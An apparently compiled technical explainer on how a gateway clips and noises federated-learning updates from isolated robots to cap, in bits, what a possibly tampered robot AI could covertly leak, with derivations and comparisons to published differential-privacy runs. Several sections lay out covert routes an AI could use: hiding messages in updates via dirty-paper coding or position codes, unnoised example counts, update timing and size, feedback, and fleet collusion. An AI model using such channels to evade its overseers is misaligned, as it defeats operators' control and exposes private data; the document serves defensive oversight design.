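# Noise on exported robot model updates: limiting covert leakage while the model still learns

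## Why updates from an isolated robot are clipped and noised

Many robots now run on large neural networks, which improve when engineers train them further on what the robots did at work. Some sites cannot let that data leave, because recordings of a robot at work can expose private rooms, people's routines and proprietary procedures (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *RoboFL*). An operator may also keep a robot off every outside network because someone could have tampered with its AI, or because nobody is sure what the AI would do with a connection.

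Such a site may still want its robots to contribute to a model that many sites share. Each robot can train on its own recordings and send out only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The changes leave through a gateway, a separate machine that the robot's AI does not control. The list of changes that one robot sends out in one round of training is its exported update, and d is the number of exported parameters, meaning the number of values in that list.

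The drawback of this arrangement is that an isolated site cannot send out complete recordings of its robots' work for training. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots sent such recordings, each 1.58 gigabytes, to cloud servers, where a training system picked out successful stretches for the shared model to imitate. The success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

### One round of federated learning

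Training a shared model from updates alone is called federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definition, in which participants keep their raw data and exchange only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation".

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with robots in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*. A central server sends every site the current shared model. Each site trains its copy on local demonstrations, for 250 steps in most of the experiments, and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to get its update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round. If three robots with equal amounts of data change one parameter by +0.02, +0.04 and −0.03, that parameter in the shared model changes by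 +0.01.

Duan and colleagues' strongest model was π0.5, a network of about three billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. With eight simulated sites, it succeeded in 97.5% of trials, against 97.0% for the same model trained on pooled data. On physical arms, federated training fell behind, reaching 55.0% with two sites where pooled training reached 70.8%, and 43.3% against 67.8% with three. Duan and colleagues suspect differences between the sites, especially in how each arm was calibrated. At two sites, the recorded angles for one wrist joint did not overlap. The averaged model usually found the right cube but then fumbled the grasp. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on a real arm, with 59.2% for their federated method and 46.9% for a centrally trained model, though their server also trained on some data of its own. So federated learning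 does work for robots, but on real hardware it can lose precision even before noise is added.

### What an update could hide

Allowing only model updates to leave an isolated robot does little to limit how much information can leave, because updates are large. A full update of π0.5 in these experiments had 3.62 billion 16-bit values, or 7.24 gigabytes. If the sender could choose every bit, that update could hold four of the phone-packaging recordings. Even a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that engineers train while the rest of the model stays fixed, had 0.12 billion values and could carry up to 1.9 billion bits.

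A covert channel is a path that carries information against a system's rules. Security engineers have long preferred to limit such channels where they cannot remove them. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of the 1980s, calls a channel "high" above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of a computer terminal at the time, and accepts less than 1 bit per second in most settings. It also warns that narrowing a channel often slows the system for its legitimate users. A robot that exported 16 billion bits once a day would average about 185,000 bits per second. Even 1 bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or several pages of text, so a limit of a few bits per update is much stricter than the guideline.

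The gateway can't reliably catch hidden messages by inspecting updates, because it would need to know what each update would look like without one. That depends on the robot's recordings and on random choices made during training, and a well-encrypted message looks like random digits anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) makes the same point about gateways between isolated networks in general. It calls the ways of hiding data inside valid data "effectively unlimited" and concludes that a gateway handling complex data can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels. *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* (Costa, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021) proposed using federated learning to pass hidden messages.

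The gateway can instead provide a covert ceiling, an upper bound in bits on how much a sender could hide in its exports, whatever code it uses. Clipping the updates and adding noise to them produces this bound.

### Clipping and noise

The gateway first clips the update. It treats the update's d values as an arrow in d-dimensional space and computes the arrow's length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. If the length exceeds a fixed maximum, the clip norm C, the gateway scales every value down by the same factor until the length equals C. This shortens the arrow without changing its direction. For example, an update of (3, 4) has length 5, so with a clip norm of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8).

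The gateway then draws a separate random number for each value from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and adds it to that value. The noise multiplier z is the noise's standard deviation divided by the clip norm C. With C = 1 and z = 0.5, about two thirds of the random numbers fall between −0.5 and +0.5, and the update (0.6, 0.8) might leave the site as (0.9, 0.4). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same two quantities for Google's phone keyboard in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. For British English, they tried a noise multiplier of 7 and settled on a clip norm of 5, which makes the standard deviation 35.

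Clipping and noise limit how much a robot can signal through an update. Suppose an update has a single value, and the robot sends +C for "yes" and −C for "no". With a noise multiplier of z = 0.5, a receiver who reads the sign of the noised value is right about 98 times in 100. At z = 10, the receiver is right 54 times in 100, barely better than chance. The robot can't easily get around this by using more parameters, because the clip norm applies to the whole update. If it spreads its message evenly over a billion values, it has to shrink each one to about 1/32,000 of C, while the noise on each value stays the same. A code can still combine many faint signals, but information theory limits how much any code can convey, and a short formula gives that limit in bits from the noise multiplier.

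Neither clipping nor noise is enough alone. Without clipping, the robot could multiply its message by a million, making the noise too small to hide it. The gateway also has to draw the random numbers for the noise, because a robot that chose them could encode its message in them.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, apply the same idea to ordinary privacy. They treat the exported parameters as a communication channel and use noise to limit how much information it can carry per round. Multiplying that limit by the number of rounds gives a bound on the total. For example, a limit of 10 bits per round over 100 rounds allows at most 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text. They assume that the sender is honest and that the attacker receives the parameters and tries to reconstruct the data behind them, so they can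 calculate the noise from how honest parameters vary. A robot that may be hiding a message in its parameters need not follow that pattern, so the hard limit on the message's length has to come from clipping.

### Differential privacy

Most of what researchers know about training with clipped and noisy updates comes from differential privacy, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset". It guarantees that the result of a computation would have been nearly as likely if one contribution had been missing. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the usual definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a randomised procedure, such as training a model. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S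 of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so a result with a 1% chance when a record is missing has at most about a 2.7% chance when the record is present, plus δ. The small allowance δ covers rare cases in which the e^ε bound fails. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound for that 1% result is above 100% and doesn't limit it. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning researchers still often accept ε values up to 10. Daly and colleagues report that Google's keyboard models have ε between 0.994 and 13.69, with δ at one in ten billion.

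The meaning of the guarantee depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. It may be one training example, one user or one robot. If a robot has 300 recorded demonstrations, example-level protection hides whether any single demonstration was in the training data, while robot-level protection hides all 300 together. A limit on covert leakage needs the robot as its unit, because a dishonest robot controls its entire update. However, Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that protecting whole users takes significantly more noise than protecting single examples, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

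The standard training method processes a batch of examples together in each step. It computes a change to the model from each example, clips each change to length C, adds them up, adds noise once to the sum and divides by the batch size. With C = 1, z = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise on each value of the average has a standard deviation of 0.001. A fleet's counterpart to the batch is the cohort, the n robots whose updates the server combines in one round. Each robot may also train on batches of its own, but the gateway clips its update to the same length C and adds the same amount of noise however many demonstrations went into it. A larger batch inside the robot can therefore make the update more accurate, but it does not reduce the noise.

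Clipping and noise provide both differential privacy and the covert ceiling. Differential privacy limits how well an observer can tell whether a robot took part, while the covert ceiling limits how many bits the robot could send by taking part. Tan and colleagues note that two training runs with the same privacy budget ε can differ in how well they resist data reconstruction, for instance when their batch sizes differ. ε alone therefore does not determine how much a dishonest robot could leak.

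### Two demands on one setting

The gateway's noise must be strong enough that each robot can hide only a few bits per round in its update, but weak enough that the cohort's average update still points roughly towards a better model.

These demands conflict sharply because noise is added to every exported parameter. The noise's total length is about z × C × √d, while the update can be no longer than C. For the π0.5 adapter, with 0.12 billion values and z = 1, the noise on one robot's update is about 11,000 times as long as the longest update the gateway allows. For the full model, it is about 60,000 times as long. In successful private training, the noise left after averaging is much closer to the clip norm. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) reports that at the best batch sizes this noise was 0.4 to 0.6 times the clip norm for an image classifier with about two million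 parameters, and 0.7 to 2.4 times for language models. The privacy unit there was a single image or a single passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which is much less to hide than a robot.

Whether one noise setting can meet both demands depends on how much of that gap engineers can close by other means. A pretrained model that already has most of the skill needs fewer rounds. Xu and colleagues saved about 1,000 rounds by first training on public web text. Such a model may also need to export less. With π0.5, the adapter did as well as the full update at a thirtieth of the size, but SmolVLA, a model with far less pretraining, fell from 75% to 55% when Duan and colleagues made the same switch. The usual remedy in private training is larger batches, which spread the same amount of noise over more examples. Ponomareva and colleagues say the relevant question is usually how much data and computation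 a model needs, and seldom whether privacy will work at all.

For robots, that advice mostly means using larger fleets. Xu and colleagues compared keyboard models trained with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 against models trained with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The larger cohort reached similar or slightly better final accuracy with thirteen times the noise, because 0.54/500 and 7/6,500 are both about 0.0011, which leaves the same noise on each value of the average. But Google's server added its noise once, to the combined update. A site that trusts nobody outside has to add full-strength noise to every update before it leaves, and averaging then reduces the noise far more slowly as the fleet grows.

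## Computing the noise for a chosen limit in bits

An operator who wants to cap hidden messages at, say, 3 bits per update can find the noise multiplier that gives that cap from the theory of noisy radio and telephone links. A robot that hides a message in a noised update is like a transmitter with limited power on a noisy line. The clip norm C corresponds to the power, and the gateway's noise corresponds to the static.

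### From one value to a whole update

Take an update with a single value. The founder of information theory, Shannon, in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, derived the maximum rate at which binary digits can pass through a noisy channel. For one value with Gaussian noise, the maximum is

½ × log2(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the average square of the signal and N is the noise variance, the square of its standard deviation. If S equals N, the value carries at most half a bit. If S is 15 times N, it carries at most 2 bits. The sender can't beat this by choosing its signals cleverly. As TU Berlin's *The AWGN Channel* explains, a signal that itself follows a bell curve produces the most varied output for a given average square, and any other choice conveys less.

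A whole update has d values, and the gateway adds independent noise with variance z²C² to each one. Because the noise is independent, the update carries at most the sum of what its values could carry separately. Clipping makes the squares of all the values add up to at most C², and the sender can divide that allowance as it likes. Since the logarithm flattens as it rises, putting twice as much into one value yields less than twice the bits, so the best division is an equal one. Each value then gets C²/d, its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/(d × z²), and the whole update carries at most

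(d/2) × log2(1 + 1/(d × z²)) bits.

C has dropped out, because doubling the clip norm also doubles the noise. With z = 0.5, the formula gives 1.16 bits for one parameter, 2.43 for ten, 2.83 for a hundred and 2.88 for a thousand. After that it barely moves, and a billion parameters give 2.89. This is because log2(1 + x) never exceeds 1.443x. Putting 1.443x in place of the logarithm makes d drop out as well, which leaves the covert ceiling:

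ceiling = 0.72 / z² bits per update.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding* derives the same limit for a transmitter with fixed energy and unlimited time. Each moment of transmission corresponds to one parameter, so unlimited time corresponds to unlimited parameters. Engineers often express this result as a minimum energy per bit, which *Joint source-channel coding with feedback* (2015) traces back to Shannon. Here, energy corresponds to squared length, and each bit needs at least 1.39 × z² × C². A clipped update has a squared length of at most C², which is enough for about one bit at z = 0.85.

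To find the noise for a chosen ceiling, the operator turns the formula around:

z = 0.85 / √(bits per update).

Cutting the ceiling to a quarter therefore takes twice the noise.

| Noise multiplier z | Ceiling per update | Ceiling over 1,000 updates | What one update could hold at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 bits | 72,000 bits | a random 12-character password |
| 0.27 | 10 bits | 10,000 bits | a day of the year |
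| 0.49 | 3 bits | 3,000 bits | one of eight agreed messages |
| 0.85 | 1 bit | 1,000 bits | a yes or a no |
| 2.7 | 0.1 bits | 100 bits | a weak hint of a yes or a no |

### Why a billion parameters do not raise the limit

Suppose a robot exports a billion parameters and the gateway uses z = 0.5. The noise is then about 0.5 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 16,000 times as long as the longest update the gateway allows. Even with this much noise, the ceiling on leakage is still 2.9 bits.

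The noise is so long because it has a component in each of a billion directions. A receiver who has agreed on a code with the robot can ignore almost all of them and measure the exported update only along the directions the code uses. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5C, however many other directions there are. If the robot sends a full-length update in one agreed direction for "yes" and in the opposite direction for "no", the receiver is right about 98% of the time, the same as with a single parameter.

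Extra parameters give the robot more directions, and so more possible messages, but each new direction is also another place where the noise can produce a false signal. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a code that shows this. The sender puts its whole length C into one value and leaves the others at zero, and the position of that value is the message. Among M positions, the largest noise value is typically about z × C × √(2 ln M). The receiver can pick out the real signal only if C is larger than that, which requires log2 M to be below 0.72/z², the same ceiling as before.

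At z = 0.1, the noise across a billion positions produces false signals of up to about 0.6C, while the real signal is near C. With this code, the receiver therefore finds the right position more than 99.9% of the time and learns 30 bits. At z = 0.5, the false signals reach about 3C, so the real one no longer stands out. The robot could instead use a list of only eight positions, and the receiver would then pick the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

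A ceiling of 3 bits therefore limits the average amount that the receiver learns, but doesn't guarantee that 3 bits arrive reliably in a single update. Fano's inequality, a step in MIT OpenCourseWare's derivation, turns that average into a limit on how often the receiver can recover a message. If the robot tries to send a random 128-bit encryption key in one update at z = 0.5, the receiver can recover the whole key at most about 2.4% of the time with any code, and practically never with the position code.

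### Adding up the rounds

If the gateway draws fresh noise every round, the per-round limits add up. A robot that exports T updates has in effect sent one long update of T × d values whose squares sum to at most T × C², so it can leak at most 0.72 × T/z² bits in total. With a limit of 3 bits per round, the limit over 1,000 rounds is 3,000 bits.

Small leaks matter because they add up over rounds. At z = 2.7, a receiver reading a "yes" or "no" from one update is right only 64% of the time. If the robot repeats the same answer for 100 rounds, the receiver can average the exports and be right about 99.99% of the time. The robot could instead use those 100 rounds to send a longer message of up to 10 bits.

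An operator should therefore start from a total for the whole training run and work back to the noise:

z = 0.85 × √(rounds / total bits).

Keeping the total leakage over 1,000 rounds below 128 bits, the size of one encryption key, requires z = 2.4, and keeping it below one bit requires z = 27. The required noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a run with a quarter of the rounds needs half the noise for the same total leakage.

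*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) also adds up information over rounds for sites that clip and noise their whole updates. Its goal is to limit what an observer can learn about the mix of data at a site, such as how common a diagnosis is at a hospital. For a site whose updates the observer sees individually, its method gives a bound of 2.9/z² bits per round, four times the ceiling above. The paper's bound is larger because it compares two possible updates from the same site, which can lie 2C apart if they point in opposite directions. The ceiling above compares every possible update with an update of zero, which is never more than C away. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so half the distance gives a quarter of the bits. Both bounds are valid, but the smaller one lets the operator use half the noise for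 the same guarantee.

A robot that takes part in many rounds also gets feedback, because it receives the new shared model after each one. From that model it may work out part of what the noise did to its last update, especially in a small cohort, and it could then repeat or correct its message. Feedback doesn't raise the ceiling, because the clip norm and fresh noise still limit every new update, whatever the robot has learned from earlier ones, but it can help the robot get closer to the ceiling. *Minimum Energy to Send k Bits Through the Gaussian Channel* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdu, 2011) shows that a sender without feedback needs a message of at least a million bits to get within about half a percent of the minimum energy per bit. A sender with perfect feedback can send even a single bit without error at that minimum. Even without feedback, modern error-correcting codes come within 0.5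 decibels of the limit, or about 12% more energy per bit, according to TU Berlin's *Chapter Summary*. An operator should therefore assume that a capable robot could leak nearly as many bits as the ceiling allows over a long run.

### What fits in a few thousand bits

A total of 3,000 bits is tiny compared with the robot's recordings. At 3 bits per round, exporting one 1.58-gigabyte recording from the phone-packaging experiment would take more than four billion rounds, and a small 10-kilobyte photograph would take about 27,000. The limit therefore rules out smuggling out video, maps of a building or a copy of the model's parameters.

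Short secrets could still leak. In 1,000 rounds, a robot could send 23 encryption keys of 128 bits each, or 375 characters of uncompressed text. With good compression, which gets ordinary English below 2 bits per character, it could send more than 1,500 characters. One key would take 43 rounds, and a location anywhere on Earth, accurate to a square metre, would take 17.

Some of the most damaging messages need only one bit, such as whether a particular person is in the building. A robot and an outside accomplice could also agree beforehand that one pattern means "start" and another means "wait". No practical amount of noise can block such a message over an unlimited number of rounds. The operator can choose how many rounds the message will take and stop exporting before then.

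### The honest update does not hide the message

The robot's honest update might seem to provide extra protection. The receiver doesn't know what the update would have been without a message, so the honest part looks like more noise. If it worked like noise, the gateway could add less of its own.

Costa (1983) proved in *Writing on dirty paper* that interference does not lower the limit if the sender knows it, even if the receiver doesn't. Costa's channel has a signal with power P, interference with variance Q and noise with variance N. If neither side knows the interference, each value carries at most ½ × log2(1 + P/(Q + N)) bits. If the sender knows it, the limit rises to ½ × log2(1 + P/N) bits, the same as with no interference. With P = N = 1 and Q = 99, the limit rises from 0.007 bits to 0.5 bits, about 70 times as much.

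The title compares the sender to someone writing on a sheet covered in dirt. The reader can't tell dirt from ink, but the writer sees the spots and can fit the message around them. For example, suppose the two sides agree that a value near an even whole number means 0 and a value near an odd one means 1. If the honest value is 7.3, the sender moves it to 8 for a 0 and to 7 for a 1. If it is 1,007.3, the sender moves it to 1,008 or 1,007. The shift is never more than 1, however large the honest value is, and the receiver only checks whether the result is closer to an even or an odd number. Khisti, Erez and colleagues (2006) mention digital watermarking as an application, where a publisher hides a mark in a picture and the picture is the known interference.

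A robot can compute its honest update exactly, so only the gateway's noise counts in the formula. The ceiling of 0.72/z² bits covers everything in the update, honest and hidden. A robot could also hide a message in an update that still trains the shared model almost normally. If the message's norm were a tenth of the clip norm, the robot could send about a hundredth of the ceiling, because the number of bits grows with the square of the norm. At z = 0.1, that is about 0.7 bits per round, or 700 bits over 1,000 rounds.

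### Conditions for the ceiling

The ceiling holds only if the robot can't predict the gateway's noise. If it could, the noise would be interference known to the sender, which by Costa's theorem would no longer limit the message. The receiver mustn't know the noise either, because it could subtract it. The gateway therefore needs a secret source of random numbers and must draw new ones every round. If it used the same noise twice, anyone could subtract one export from the other and get the exact difference between the two updates. Faults in the software that generates the noise can cause similar leaks.

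Clipping also has to apply to the whole update at once. Some training systems clip each layer separately. If 100 layers can each have length up to C, the full update can be 10C long, which raises the ceiling at z = 0.5 from 2.9 bits to 288. Rangwala and colleagues point out that the number of training steps behind the update does not affect the ceiling.

The ceiling does not apply to numbers that leave the robot without noise. Federated learning systems often collect the number of training examples from each site to give sites with more data more weight in the average. A suspect robot could hide a message in that number. A single 32-bit number without noise can carry 32 bits, eleven times the ceiling for an update with a billion parameters at z = 0.5. The gateway should compute such numbers itself, replace them with constants, or leave them out.

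The robot can also send a message through whether it exports an update, when it does so, and how large the file is. If it decides whether to take part in each round, that choice can carry one bit. If it can choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to send its update, it gains almost 10 bits, and a choice among 1,000 file sizes adds as many again. The gateway can close these paths by sending a file of fixed size at a fixed time in every round. When the robot has nothing to contribute, the gateway sends an update of zero plus the usual noise. None of this covers the robot's movements, sounds or lights, which could also carry a message. The ceiling also applies to each robot separately, so a fleet can exceed it if its robots send parts or copies of one hidden message.

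### Protecting honest data and stopping a deliberate sender

The closest published work, by Tan and colleagues, protects an honest participant's training data. They choose the noise so that one round can leak at most a set amount, κ, and their formula for the leak is

½ × Σ ln((λ + σ)/σ),

where σ is the noise variance and each λ is the variance of the honest parameters along one direction. The result is in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. For a clipped update, Tan and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It is 1.44/z² bits, twice the ceiling above, because a factor of one half drops out in their proof.

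A small example in their paper shows how noise that depends on honest behavior can fail. They train a model with a single parameter, W, on random data and allow 1 nat per round. When W is 2, the honest update has a variance of 16, and noise with a variance of 2.5 is enough. One step later, W is 6 and the update's variance is 144, so the same noise would let 2 nats through. The participant therefore has to recalculate the noise in every round, which a fixed clip norm makes unnecessary.

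Tan and colleagues then prove that the attacker's average squared reconstruction error can't fall below a floor, which shrinks exponentially as the attacker learns more. For one color image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the floor halves with every 1,536 bits. Three bits lower it by only about 0.1%, so they are almost useless for reconstructing the picture. But a deliberate sender can use the same 3 bits to pick one of eight agreed messages.

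They tested κ at 50, 100, 200 and 300 nats over 10,000 rounds, training four image classifiers on four datasets. Their strictest setting, 50 nats, equals 72 bits per round, the same as the most permissive row in the table above. They attacked the classifiers with gradient inversion, which searches for images that would produce the observed update. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the attacker's squared error for the network LeNet was 0.14 without a defense, 0.33 at 300 nats and 0.72 at 50. For the larger ResNet10, the error was 0.09 without a defense, 0.21 at 300 nats and 0.23 at 50, so tightening the limit helped much less. Lower limits also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on every dataset.

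These results show that noise makes known attacks harder, but the proven floor gives little assurance over a whole run. Even 50 nats per round adds up to 500,000 nats over 10,000 rounds, which makes the floor for one image practically zero.

Their most efficient method would also fail against a dishonest robot. They add the noise to the training images instead of the parameters. For the network VGG16, this lengthened training by 5%, while the standard private method lengthened it by 485%. An honest participant's update can't reveal more about the images than the noised images contain, but a dishonest robot could ignore the noised images and write any message it liked into the update.

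The two threats also differ in how much a batch can leak. Tan and colleagues compare their method with standard private training, where the clip norm applies to each example. For batches of 64 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, their bound is 100 nats, or 144 bits. This bound assumes that honest examples vary independently, so their contributions partly cancel. A dishonest robot could make all 64 contributions identical, so that their sum is 64 times the clip norm and the bound rises to about 4,600 bits. If the gateway clips the whole update to C and uses the same multiplier, the bound is 1.1 bits.

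## What published private training runs would leak by the same measure

Engineers have already trained many models with clipping and Gaussian noise, and those runs show how much noise learning can tolerate. Their papers usually state the protection as ε and δ, not in bits. To compare these runs with the gateway's covert ceiling, an operator has to convert ε and δ to bits. The simplest way is to convert them to ρ, another measure of privacy, first.

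### From a privacy guarantee to bits

Bun and Steinke introduced ρ in 2016 as part of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Let P and Q be the distributions of results that the same training procedure produces from any two datasets that differ in one privacy unit. The procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the Rényi divergence of order α between P and Q, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most ρ × α for every α above 1. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over results y drawn from P, so the KL divergence is at most ρ.

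This limits what a robot can hide. Suppose the robot chooses a message m, and nothing else in the training depends on m. Let P(m) be the distribution of results when the robot sends m, let R be the average of these distributions over all messages, and let Q be the distribution when the robot contributes nothing. The information that the result carries about the message is the average of KL(P(m), R), and

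average KL(P(m), R) = average KL(P(m), Q) − KL(R, Q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the information can't exceed the average of KL(P(m), Q), which is at most ρ nats, or about 1.44ρ bits. Cuff and Yu studied the same link between differential privacy and information in 2016.

For Gaussian noise, the result agrees with the ceiling from the previous section. The KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. An update of length C under noise with standard deviation zC therefore gives ρ = 1/(2z²), and 1.44ρ is 0.72/z² bits. Over T rounds, ρ adds up to T/(2z²).

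The usual formula for turning ρ into a privacy budget is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

Solving it for ρ gives √ρ = √(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)). With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, √ρ is 4.42 − 3.39, so ρ is about 1.05 and the whole run can leak at most 1.5 bits about one unit. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.03 bits. The formula slightly overstates ε for a given ρ, and an exact calculation for Gaussian noise puts ρ at 1.39 for ε = 8, or 2.0 bits. These figures apply when every unit takes part in every round. An engineer could reach the 1.5-bit limit in a single round with z = 0.69 or over 1,000 rounds with z = 22.

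### Why ε and δ do not fix the number of bits

The conversion above requires knowing that the noise is Gaussian and that every unit always takes part. Without that knowledge, the same ε and δ allow very different amounts of leakage.

A procedure that publishes a robot's entire update once in 100,000 runs, and nothing otherwise, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because δ allows a failure that rare. A full update of π0.5, the robot model from the federated experiments, holds 57.9 billion bits, so this procedure leaks 579,000 bits per run on average. If δ is zero, no such failure can happen, and the ratio between two probabilities never exceeds e^ε, which limits the leak to 1.44ε bits. At ε = 8, the limit is 11.5 bits, almost eight times the figure for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵.

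The noise multiplier avoids this ambiguity. If a paper gives z, the ceiling for one participation is 0.72/z² bits, whatever ε the paper reports.

### What counts as one unit

A guarantee with a small ε can apply to a unit much smaller than one robot's data. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained at ε = 2 with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit. A long document could fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so it doesn't cover the document as a whole, let alone everything one person wrote.

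For one comparison in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on medical abstracts and then trained a small model on the text it generated. The small model predicted 39.6% of words correctly when the fine-tuning had no privacy protection and 36.8% when it had a privacy budget of ε = 1. That is a small loss for a strict budget, but the budget covers only a single record, in this case one abstract.

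A sender who controls several units can align them, as with the batch of 64 examples in the previous section. Ten sequences in one VaultGemma batch would raise the ceiling from 1.9 bits to 191 bits. A published multiplier therefore applies to robots only if the gateway clips the robot's entire update as one unit.

### Secret sampling

Many private runs use only a random part of the data in each round and keep the selection secret. An observer then can't tell whether a given unit took part, which lowers ε without any extra noise. Suppose a unit takes part with probability q, and its presence makes any result at most e^ε times as likely. Averaged over whether the unit takes part, any result becomes at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1) times as likely, and the new ε is the natural log of that factor. With q = 1/72, an ε of 7 falls to 2.8 and an ε of 1 falls to 0.024.

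*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the noise multipliers for many combinations of cohort and population size. The runs lasted 20 rounds, with δ set to three in a million. The table shows the cases with 1,000 clients per round, each a simulated device holding its own text.

| Clients in total | z at ε = 7 | Bits per participation | z at ε = 1 | Bits per participation |
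|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.35 | 0.064 | 19.3 | 0.002 |
| 4,000 | 1.23 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 72,000 | 0.52 | 2.7 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| 133,000 | 0.475 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

At ε = 7, a client in the largest population can leak about 50 times as much in one round as a client in the smallest, but its average leak over the whole run isn't higher because it rarely takes part. With 72,000 clients, each one joins 0.28 rounds on average, which allows about 0.7 bits over the run. With 1,000 clients, each one joins all 20 rounds, but the stronger noise limits the total to 1.3 bits.

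A robot fleet can't count on rare participation to limit leakage. A robot that sends an update knows that it took part, and it can agree with an accomplice to repeat its message every time. If it exports in all 20 rounds at z = 0.52, it can leak up to 53 bits. By the usual formula, ε for a client that certainly took part is about 12 after one round and about 80 after 20. The paper's figure for the same noise is 7.

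Secret sampling is also hard to carry out. Ganesh and Charles point out that random sampling isn't feasible in federated learning because devices are not available in every round. Google trains its keyboard models with DP-FTRL, a method that doesn't need secret sampling and uses noise that is correlated between rounds. For 1,000 of 72,000 clients at ε = 7, Hou and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 8.9 with DP-FTRL, compared with 0.52 with secret sampling. The formula 0.72/z² assumes fresh noise in every round, so it does not apply directly to DP-FTRL.

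### Protecting everything one user contributed

In 2024, two research groups independently tested how well language models learn when the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data. Their experiments are closer to the robot case than experiments that protect single sequences.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) first trained a 350-million-parameter model without differential privacy on public web text, after removing near-copies of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned it on two datasets, Stack Overflow and CC-News. Stack Overflow has 135.8 million questions and answers from 342,477 users of a programming site. CC-News has about 708,000 news articles from 8,759 websites, and each website counted as one user.

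They compared two ways of protecting a user. In example-level sampling, the trainer caps the number of examples per user, draws random examples, clips each one separately and adds enough noise to cover all of a user's examples together. In user-level sampling, the trainer draws random users, averages the changes from each user's examples, clips each user's average once and adds noise to the sum. User-level sampling clips a user's contribution the way the gateway clips a robot's update.

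In earlier calculations, ε grew exponentially with the number of examples per user, which made example-level sampling look hopeless. Those calculations allowed for all of a user's examples landing in the same batch, which practically never happens with 32 examples that each have a 1% chance of being drawn. Charles and colleagues instead used the actual probability of each number of a user's examples landing in a batch. Their ε grows almost in proportion to the cap on examples per user, and they proved that no tighter general bound exists.

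In example-level sampling, a low cap on examples per user discards data, and a high cap requires more noise. A cap near the median worked well, at 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for CC-News. In user-level sampling, the trainer has to split a fixed amount of computation between more users and more examples per user. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, adding users worked better until the cohort reached 512, after which it was better to start taking more than one example from each. Earlier federated experiments typically used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss, meaning better predictions, with 64 examples from each of 4,096 users, for about the same computation.

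More examples per user still help, because random differences between the examples cancel in the average. This makes the user's update shorter, so the trainer can lower the clip norm, and the noise with it, without changing the ceiling on covert leakage.

User-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every Stack Overflow setting and better in many CC-News settings. It also gained more from extra computation. Both methods beat the model without fine-tuning in every setting tested, with ε from 1 to 64. Charles and colleagues report in the paper that user-level sampling had its largest advantage under strict privacy, but Google's later account, by Ganesh and Charles, lists strict privacy among the exceptions where it did worse on CC-News.

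In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Chua, Huang and colleagues compared nearly the same two methods on smaller datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-2, mostly the 125-million-parameter version, by training only a small adapter. One dataset held 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron, with each sender as a privacy unit. The median sender had written two emails and the most prolific 5,049, so protecting single emails would have left some people far more exposed than others. The other dataset held 9,600 records of book summaries, with each book as a privacy unit.

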